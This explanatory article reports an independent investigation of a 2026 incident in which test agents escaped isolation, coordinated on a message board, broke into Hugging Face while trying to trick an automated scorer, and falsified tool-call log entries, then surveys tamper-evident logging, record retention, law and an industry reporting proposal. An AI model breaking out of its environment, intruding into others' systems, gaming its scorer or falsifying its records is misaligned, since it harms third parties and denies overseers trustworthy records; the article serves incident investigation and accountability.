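In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

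OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. This was probably the first time that anyone outside an AI company had investigated a large incident from raw transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

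The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company to find and hand over each set of records.

### How much was missing?

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much of the activity these covered, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found transcripts for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them.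 Allowing for some missed matches, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected the transcripts with a simple search for runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They found the agent but not the action for six more, and neither for the remaining one.

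Some transcripts ended too early to include the message. Others had lost a section because the agent's computing environment had reset, which also returned the agent's input to an earlier point. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it did not remember sending messages that it had written. If asked, it could in good faith have denied writing them, and its transcript would have supported the denial, even though the messages were still on the board.

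With one author missing out of 100, the investigators could be 95% confident that they had transcripts from the agents behind at least 95% of the messages. Their wording, "well over 95%", is slightly stronger than this sample alone supports. They also estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself, which fits the 93 messages. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of the activity.

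The test would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, because the sampled messages came from the board and OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for it. Toyota's recorders had a similar limit, since they stored data only when the car hit something. Wijk and colleagues found agents communicating elsewhere too, but judged that those messages were a small minority of the relevant ones.

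The investigators had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase. From the larger set of transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent. They also found that agents had falsified tool-call entries, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not restore the missing times in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for points where a command had shown the agent the actual time, and spaced the steps between those points evenly.

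Suppose an agent saw the time 14:00 at step 100 and 14:20 at step 140. Spacing the steps evenly would put step 110 at 14:05. But if the first step after 14:00 was a command that ran for 15 minutes, and the agent took the remaining steps at a steady pace, step 110 happened just after 14:16.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the known times on either side. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because agents often saw the time at several points close together, so a hidden time usually had other known times near it. Where known times were sparse, the errors could be much larger, and the largest was about nine hours.

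OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. For ten of these, the investigators already had times from the transcript, which were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between actions with known times, and the investigators' estimates for them were right to within a few minutes. This is a useful check because the exact times came from a different source, but only ten estimates were tested. Even if a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, a random ten would contain no bad ones about 6% of the time.

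An error of a few minutes could affect a claim about which of two agents acted first, but not the main sequence, which runs from the first messages on 8 July to the height of the attack on the afternoon of 11 July. The rebuilt times show that many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues inferred that something outside the agents had probably ended their runs, but didn't know what.

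### AI analysts

There were too many transcripts for three people to read in six days, and many were millions of tokens long. The investigators had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free.

These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the messages were hard to understand without a lot of context, so they often had to trust the analysts.

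Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analyst did not make the deception clear. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

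A reader with this charitable bias is unlikely to invent misconduct, so there is good reason to accept the finding that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds. The investigators could also check it against the agents' own words, such as "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Their finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people is weaker, because a charitable reader could miss the signs. An early search for deception had already missed the falsified entries. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they were studying the same agents' behaviour, so their agreement adds little evidence.

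The finding that no agent warned a human is better supported. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered warning a human and none that tried. A warning would probably also have left a trace with whoever received it, yet OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after a monitoring alert on 19 July.

Having another company's model read some of the same transcripts would have been a useful check, because its mistakes would be less likely to match Sol's.

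### What were the agents looking for?

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. The two reports largely agree about what happened but differ about why. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve the test tasks and attacked Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might host solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

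The order of events supports Wijk and colleagues. The agents worked out how to produce the answer to any task within hours of setting up the board, about two days before the attack began. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of the activity on the board was about finding ways around this check.

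The agents' stated reasons support the same conclusion but are also compatible with OpenAI's version. An AI analyst sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The analyst classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and the other material for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. Most agents gave both reasons, so the two reports differ mainly in emphasis.

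The agents also wrongly believed that scoring included a check of their transcripts. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had. This belief is known only from the agents' reasoning and messages, much as what the Asiana pilot expected of the automatic throttle was known only from his testimony.

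Hugging Face's server logs could not have shown why the agents acted, because an agent looking for answers and one looking for clues about the scorer might request the same files. Fortune (2026), writing about Hugging Face's own post-mortem in July, described the agents as looking for answers, which was a reasonable reading of what they did. Only the transcripts suggested that they were looking for clues about the scorer. A model's reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what drives it, but these agents had also spent days working towards the goal they described.

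Another possible cause was the test. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires. According to OpenAI, the hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If those figures describe the amount of discussion, hard tasks were discussed about 47 times as much as easier ones, on average.

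This is good evidence that impossible tasks drew agents to the board. A replay with solvable tasks would be a better test, but Wijk and colleagues could not run one because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to the model either.

### Which findings have independent support?

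Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI drew on the work of Wijk and colleagues when writing its report, and both reports relied on records that OpenAI kept. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, also helped OpenAI validate its understanding of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). Another expert who reads the same log can catch mistakes in how it was interpreted, but not errors in the log itself.

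The board and the transcripts are partly independent, because a reset could erase part of a transcript without affecting the board. But OpenAI supplied both, so comparing them can't reveal whether it left anything out. Hugging Face kept its own records and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. These records provide a second source, independent of OpenAI, for some findings.

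| Finding | Evidence from OpenAI's records | Evidence from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Transcripts, messages and stolen credentials | Traces of the attack, and credentials it had already revoked |
| The agents lost access on 13 July | Agents noted that their credentials had stopped working | Its own account of when it shut them out |
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Messages and transcripts | None |
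| About 700 agents took part in the attack | An AI analyst's reading of the transcripts | None, although it counted the attackers' actions |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Reasoning, messages and the order of events | None |
| The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved | OpenAI's records of which model produced each transcript | None |

The credentials are especially strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved in the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already done so. It is very unlikely that both companies would have identified the same credentials if OpenAI's agents had not been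 involved.

Hugging Face's records also provide a rough check on the number of attackers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the company had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That averages only about 25 for each of 700 agents, although some agents ran for days. Both figures can be right if many agents joined briefly or did supporting work that never reached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues counted such work as taking part, so the figure of about 700 may include many agents that never acted on Hugging Face's systems.

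The two reports also differ on how many credentials an agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked, while OpenAI reports 14. The smaller figure may cover only the first ones the agent tried, and Hugging Face's list of revoked credentials could probably resolve the difference.

Most of what is known about the weeks before the attack comes from OpenAI alone. According to its report, agents left each other notes from May onwards. The report also describes an alert on 27 June that led staff to an improvised message board, after which the staff on duty advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the same report. These admissions are more believable because they embarrass OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell whether there were other warnings.

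Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and it showed agents already using a message board. OpenAI told them that it had switched to a fresh installation of the software on that date, which erased the earlier messages. But OpenAI wrote in its report that it had preserved the old installation's storage. If the messages are still there, a later investigation could read them.

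### Was the access too narrow?

Critics argued that OpenAI had too much control for the investigation to count as independent. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's response, and whether training had produced the behaviour. Critics also objected that the investigators could not run the main model and had relied on an AI model involved in the attack to analyse the attack.

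According to The Decoder, METR had called for outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. In this case, the investigators got transcripts and interviews, but no access to the main model or the training data.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version included more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the public report, so they had to paraphrase others. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers can't check this or compare the paraphrases with the originals.

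The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this worry had influenced some of their decisions during drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. Air accident investigators have less reason to worry about discouraging airlines, because an airline can't decide whether there will be an investigation.

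METR replied to the concern about access that bringing in outsiders early is valuable even with these limits, and that OpenAI had set an "excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". OpenAI shared raw reasoning, answered questions during its own investigation and twice invited the investigators back. But it published less of the evidence than Hugging Face did. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it had given the agents, and contained none of the code or system evidence that Hugging Face had included in its post-mortem. The outside investigators could read the agents' instructions, and reported that these clearly limited each agent to one permitted method.

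The gap in the first set of transcripts supports both sides. The outside investigators found that they had only about 30% of the relevant activity, and their questions led OpenAI to provide most of the rest. But they had offered to publish with the smaller set and describe its limits, and OpenAI had at first accepted. The fuller report exists because OpenAI later chose to collect more data, and it could have declined.

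## Who writes and keeps the records, and can they be trusted?

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' transcripts only because OpenAI chose to hand them over. An airline has no such choice after a crash, because US rules require it to preserve the recorders and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them. From then on, the airline can't lose the recordings or decide who hears them. An AI developer usually writes and stores its own log and decides when to delete it, even if the log would embarrass the company.

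The log may still be accurate, since companies need accurate records to repair their own software. But an investigator has to ask what the company could have changed or lost, and whether anyone else would have noticed. Car makers are in a similar position, and a lawsuit against Tesla depended partly on what had happened to one file.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

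The file was a "collision snapshot" of what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, traces its history from court records. The car automatically uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, and Tesla's headquarters confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. A member of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla probably deleted the central copy later.

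Keeping two copies normally protects against this, but Tesla's cars deleted the first copy once the second was safe. The snapshot survived in the car because a deleted file's contents often stay in place until the computer reuses the space.

About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive for him and said the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. An engineer who testified for the plaintiffs explained that switching the computer on could start a software update and put the snapshot at risk. Air accident investigators forbid downloads at the crash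 site partly to avoid such losses.

The plaintiffs got the computers back from the police in 2024 and asked a hacker known online as greentheonly for help. Working from an exact copy of the computer's contents, he found the snapshot data within minutes, along with the message confirming that Tesla had received it. The message showed that the file had reached Tesla, but Tesla could still have lost it or failed to find it afterwards, which is what the company told the jury. Tesla also said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the testimony about a deletion unless Tesla had another copy.

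Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. Intent matters in such disputes because US federal courts can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it.

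Both sides then used the recovered data, which showed that the car detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 miles an hour, or 91 feet a second, it would have reached the pedestrian about 1.3 seconds later. The plaintiffs stressed that the car had never warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. Both arguments can be true, since an attentive driver could have seen the end of the road from much further away.

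In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable for the crash and ordered it to pay $243 million. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. The case was still pending before a federal appeals court that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the court to throw out the verdict, which it says expands product liability law and awards excessive punitive damages.

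US rules require car makers to ensure that investigators can buy a tool to read an ordinary event data recorder. The collision snapshot in the Benavides case contained far more data, yet the plaintiffs needed a hacker to read it. Philip Koopman, an engineer who reviews software for self-driving cars, explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a crashed Tesla sends the company data such as whether Autopilot was on. He had no direct knowledge of the case, but the court records describe the same process. The hacker believes Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today. If he is right, investigators of newer crashes will depend more heavily on Tesla's own copy.

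### What a hash chain can reveal

If a company does produce a log, the next worry is that someone has edited it. Engineers can make edits detectable with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code, its *hash*. The same text always produces the same hash, and with a good function nobody can, in practice, find a different text that produces it too. In a *hash chain*, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

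hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)

The table applies this to three entries from the invented case of the deleted database. The four-character hashes are also invented. The widely used function SHA-256 produces hashes usually written with 64 characters.

| Entry | Input to the hash function | Original hash | Correct hash after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model asks whether it may rename some old files | Fixed starting value and entry 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
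| 2. User answers "go ahead" | 7c1e and entry 2 | b240 | 19fa |
| 3. Model calls for the deletion of *customers* | Hash of entry 2 and entry 3 | e58d | 60c3 |

Suppose someone changes the user's answer to "go ahead and delete *customers*". If they leave the hashes alone, anyone who recomputes them gets 19fa for the second entry instead of b240. If they replace b240 with 19fa, the third entry no longer matches, because its stored hash was computed using b240. To hide the change, they have to recompute every hash from the edited entry to the end.

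A person with full control of the log can do that in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be consistent. Removing the third entry from the end is even easier. The log then contains no deletion call, and the two remaining hashes are still correct.

To detect either change, an investigator needs a copy of the latest hash from someone who could not have altered it. If an outside organisation received e58d when the harness wrote the third entry, it can show that the shortened log and the rewritten one are both wrong. The organisation doesn't need to see the user's messages, and the hash doesn't reveal them.

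How often the company sends its latest hash also matters. Suppose it sends one every ten minutes, at 14:00 and 14:10. If the agent calls for the deletion at 14:07:30, someone has two and a half minutes to remove the call from the log before the next hash goes out. From 14:10, the outside copy protects the entry.

A hash can't correct an entry that was false when it was written. If a faulty harness labels the model's own sentence as the user's, as Dwyer suspected in his case, the hash chain will preserve the wrong label. A timestamp from an outside service shows only that a hash existed by a certain time; the event may have happened earlier, or not at all.

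### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified tool-call entries in about 7% of their transcripts. The best defence is to have a separate program write the log, under an account the agent can't use. One option is a *proxy*, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and copies each message as it passes. An agent that controls only its own transcript could still falsely write there that it had run the tests, but the proxy would have no record of the call.

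NovaFabric, the agent-recording software discussed earlier, can collect data through a proxy or from inside the agent's program. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes how it can then seal the record of a run. The software computes a hash of every evidence file and adds a digital signature, a timestamp and an entry in a log of sealed runs. Any later edit to a file breaks at least one of these.

Each part of the seal offers limited proof. The signature shows only that the signer had a particular secret key, so the software separately reports how strongly that key is linked to a real person or company. The timestamp is only as trustworthy as the service that issued it, because anyone can set up such a service and issue timestamps showing any time they choose. A sealed record also carries proof of its place in the log, but because nobody has signed or witnessed the log's latest hash, that proof alone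 shows only that the record is internally consistent.

Small design choices can weaken a seal too. NovaFabric's log combines hashes in pairs until one remains. Versions before 0.106 duplicated the last hash whenever the number of hashes was odd. A log of runs A, B and C therefore had the same final hash as a log of A, B, C and C, so a reader could not tell from the hash whether the last run had been entered once or twice. In newer logs, the calculation also includes the number of entries.

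The agent can also write to the folder in which NovaFabric builds the record. In earlier versions, an agent could plant a link there that made the software rewrite a file elsewhere. The current version treats the folder as untrusted once the run ends. If it finds any links, it removes them and marks the record as tampered with. But it hashes the files only at that point, so if the agent altered one during the run, the seal could protect the altered version.

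NovaFabric's records have two more limits, both resulting from choices made for convenience. Sealing is optional, so many records may have no seal. The agent also keeps working if the recorder fails, because few companies would accept a recorder that could stop their service. NovaFabric notes dropped entries in a separate file, so an investigator can know not to treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened. This would not help if the crash that lost an entry also stopped NovaFabric from writing the note.

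Seyedkazemi Ardebili argues that a provider recording its own systems "is not an independent witness" of them. The same applies to a company that runs NovaFabric on its own agents, unless it deposits the hashes elsewhere. A record kept on the receiving side, such as the cloud firm's database log in the deletion case, comes from an outsider. The company should still check what the agent's account was allowed to do, because an account with full administrative rights might be able to delete the database and also switch off or delete its log.

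### From two hours to 25

Records often disappear without any tampering. Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue investigates incidents in which employees have used AI tools without approval. In Help Net Security's interview *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, she says the first evidence to disappear is usually the firewall's record of connections to AI services, which may be the clearest sign of what data left the company and when. Some clients look for their logs for three days and then find they never stored them. Her experience may not be typical, because she sees only companies that already have a problem and her employer sells help with such problems.

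Aviation has had the same trouble with cockpit sound. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX, shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely about 15 minutes later. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it kept running on the ground until it had recorded over the whole event, because nobody cut its power in time. Investigators had to rely on interviews to learn how the crew had communicated in a very noisy cockpit.

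The 25-hour recorders that the FAA now requires in newly built aircraft would have kept the recording. Congress has set a 2030 deadline for fitting them to airliners already in service. The 25 hours include only running time, so a recorder without power can keep its contents for much longer.

The same investigation had trouble with records outside the aircraft. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair, and that somebody had put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing could not find any paperwork for the removal. Its security cameras might have shown who did the work, but Boeing kept the video for only 30 days, and nobody knew there was a reason to save it until months later. Air accident investigators are in a strong position with the recorders, but much of their other evidence depends on what companies have kept.

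### How long do AI providers keep prompts?

How long AI providers keep records depends on the product, the contract and sometimes the content. In 2025 OpenAI by default kept logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days when business customers used its models through an API, a direct connection between programs. That autumn Anthropic began keeping consumers' chats for five years if they let it train on them, compared with 30 days if they refused. It could keep a conversation for up to two years if its filters flagged a breach of its usage rules.

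These terms make misuse easier to investigate than accidents. An attempt to build malware may trigger a filter and stay on file for two years, but a request to clean up unused resources is unlikely to trigger one, even if the agent then deletes a database.

A deleted database is obvious within hours, but many errors take longer to notice, such as a wrong figure in a report that nobody checks until the end of the quarter. Suppose that half of an agent's errors are discovered within 30 days, and half of the remaining ones in each 30 days after that. If log entries are kept for 30 days, the record of half the errors will be gone before anyone looks for it. If they are kept for 180 days, this will happen with only one error in 64.

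Some business customers can get a *zero-retention* contract, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or replies after answering a request. The customer can still keep its own copy, but if the customer and someone else later disagree about what the model received, the provider has no record that could settle the dispute. For a question like Dwyer's, the only record would come from the harness, which is the software whose behavior is in question.

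### The case for deletion

Companies still have good reasons to delete chatbot records. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their colleagues and their plans to leave their jobs. Stored prompts can leak, and a lawyer or a government can demand them. European data protection law generally requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and a vague hope that the data will help some future investigation is a weak justification for keeping everything.

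Logs made for accountability can add to the risk of exposing sensitive data. NovaFabric stores full prompts and replies by default. Its scanner removes secret keys that match known patterns, but it can miss passwords and doesn't cover personal data in general.

In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The order did not apply to customers with zero-retention contracts and could not have recovered text that OpenAI had never stored.

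A provider could partly solve this by deleting a request and keeping only its hash. If the customer later produced the full text, the provider could check whether it matched. Short messages would be easy to guess, because anyone with the hash could try likely phrases such as "go ahead" until one matched. To prevent this, the customer's software could add a long random number to each message before the provider hashed it, and store that number with the customer's copy. The method would still fail if the customer lost or destroyed the text, because the provider would have no copy.

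Deleting an entry from a hash chain makes it impossible to recompute that entry's hash. Engineers can avoid this by encrypting the personal data first and hashing the encrypted version. To erase the data, they destroy the key, which makes the entry unreadable but leaves the chain intact. NovaFabric's erasure command also destroys a key. The command does not work during a *legal hold* (an instruction to preserve records for a dispute), and European law allows such an exception for legal claims.

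### Who may listen?

Aviation law protects privacy mainly by restricting access to recordings, so the recorder can keep running. The NTSB can publish the relevant parts of a transcript, but not the audio. In a lawsuit, a judge can give one side the recording if the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, but must first review it privately and limit how the parties use it. Under Annex 13, a country may disclose cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation only if its authorities decide the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

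The rules are this strict because pilots speak more freely if they don't expect to hear themselves on the news. Pilots' unions have worried about longer recordings for the same reason, since a 25-hour recording can include many conversations unrelated to an accident.

A model's users have privacy to protect in this sense, and so may the people whose data an agent handles, but the model does not. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI decided what to withhold, whereas in aviation a judge or a public authority decides.

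### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for *high-risk* systems. These include many systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and safety components of some regulated products.

Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. For most systems the article doesn't list what to record, so it leaves open whether a log must contain, for example, the full system prompt or the sampling settings. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

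Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Neither article requires a hash chain or a copy held by an outsider. Providers hold their own logs, although the authorities can demand them.

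Under the Act, a provider must also tell the authorities after a serious incident before it alters a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This could matter a great deal for replay, because investigators can't test a transcript on a model that no longer runs.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even then, the rules would probably not cover the agent in the deletion case, because managing a company's servers is not usually a high-risk use. They would probably not cover the Hugging Face incident either, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

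The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a standard, 24970, for AI system logging. It could add some of the detail that Article 12 leaves out, but companies don't have to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it.

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law sets no general period for keeping agents' transcripts, and its definition of an incident is too narrow to cover a deleted customer database. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a general deadline of 72 hours. A reporting deadline gives a company some reason to keep its records, but the company can still delete the logs after it reports.

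### SAFE: a proposal from the industry

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, proposed a voluntary system for reporting AI security incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced it as the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. It would cover both open and proprietary AI systems. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft.

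Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without authorisation or exposes confidential information. They would also have to report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a case would count even if the agent thought it was in a simulation. This rule is sensible because the operator knows that an agent has entered another company's system long before anyone can establish what the agent believed.

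Axios and Cybersecurity Dive reported these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

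After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and it published its report on 26 August. If SAFE had been in force and its 30 days had run from the alert, a preliminary report would have been due on 18 August, eight days earlier. The qualifications about legal and investigative constraints might have removed this modest gain.

The duty to preserve evidence could matter more. Members would have to keep prompts, transcripts of agents' runs, tool calls, and details of identities, permissions and credentials. Many current logs leave out permissions, so this would fill a gap. But Axios' examples of what members would have to keep don't include the model or its sampling settings. An investigator might then receive a complete transcript but, like Wijk and colleagues, be unable to re-run the model that produced most of it.

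Under the proposal, the members would preserve the evidence themselves. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness to a flight recorder because it "has visibility into everything the agent is doing". The comparison is a little generous because a harness, unlike a flight recorder, can cause the accident it records. The company that runs the harness can also edit the log, unless the log is sealed and someone outside the company has the latest hash.

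The alliance cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as its model. That system collects confidential reports of things that went wrong from pilots, controllers and others, removes their names and publishes the lessons. It leaves accidents to the NTSB. SAFE would cover serious break-ins as well as near misses, so it would try to do part of the NTSB's work without the NTSB's power to demand evidence.

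People who report to NASA also have some legal protection. The FAA generally can't use their reports to punish them, and may waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. Axios reported that SAFE has no formal protection of this kind, so a company's report of an incident might be used against it in a lawsuit. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats, but those are mostly attacks by outsiders. A company may be less forthcoming when its own agent was the attacker.

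Withholding evidence is also risky for a company. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the missing data probably had a "significant impact on the verdict" in the Benavides case. But a company will consider that risk only if it expects somebody to find out.

In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members of the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had been behind the break-ins that led to the proposal. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford of Nvidia said that hundreds of companies were still waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.
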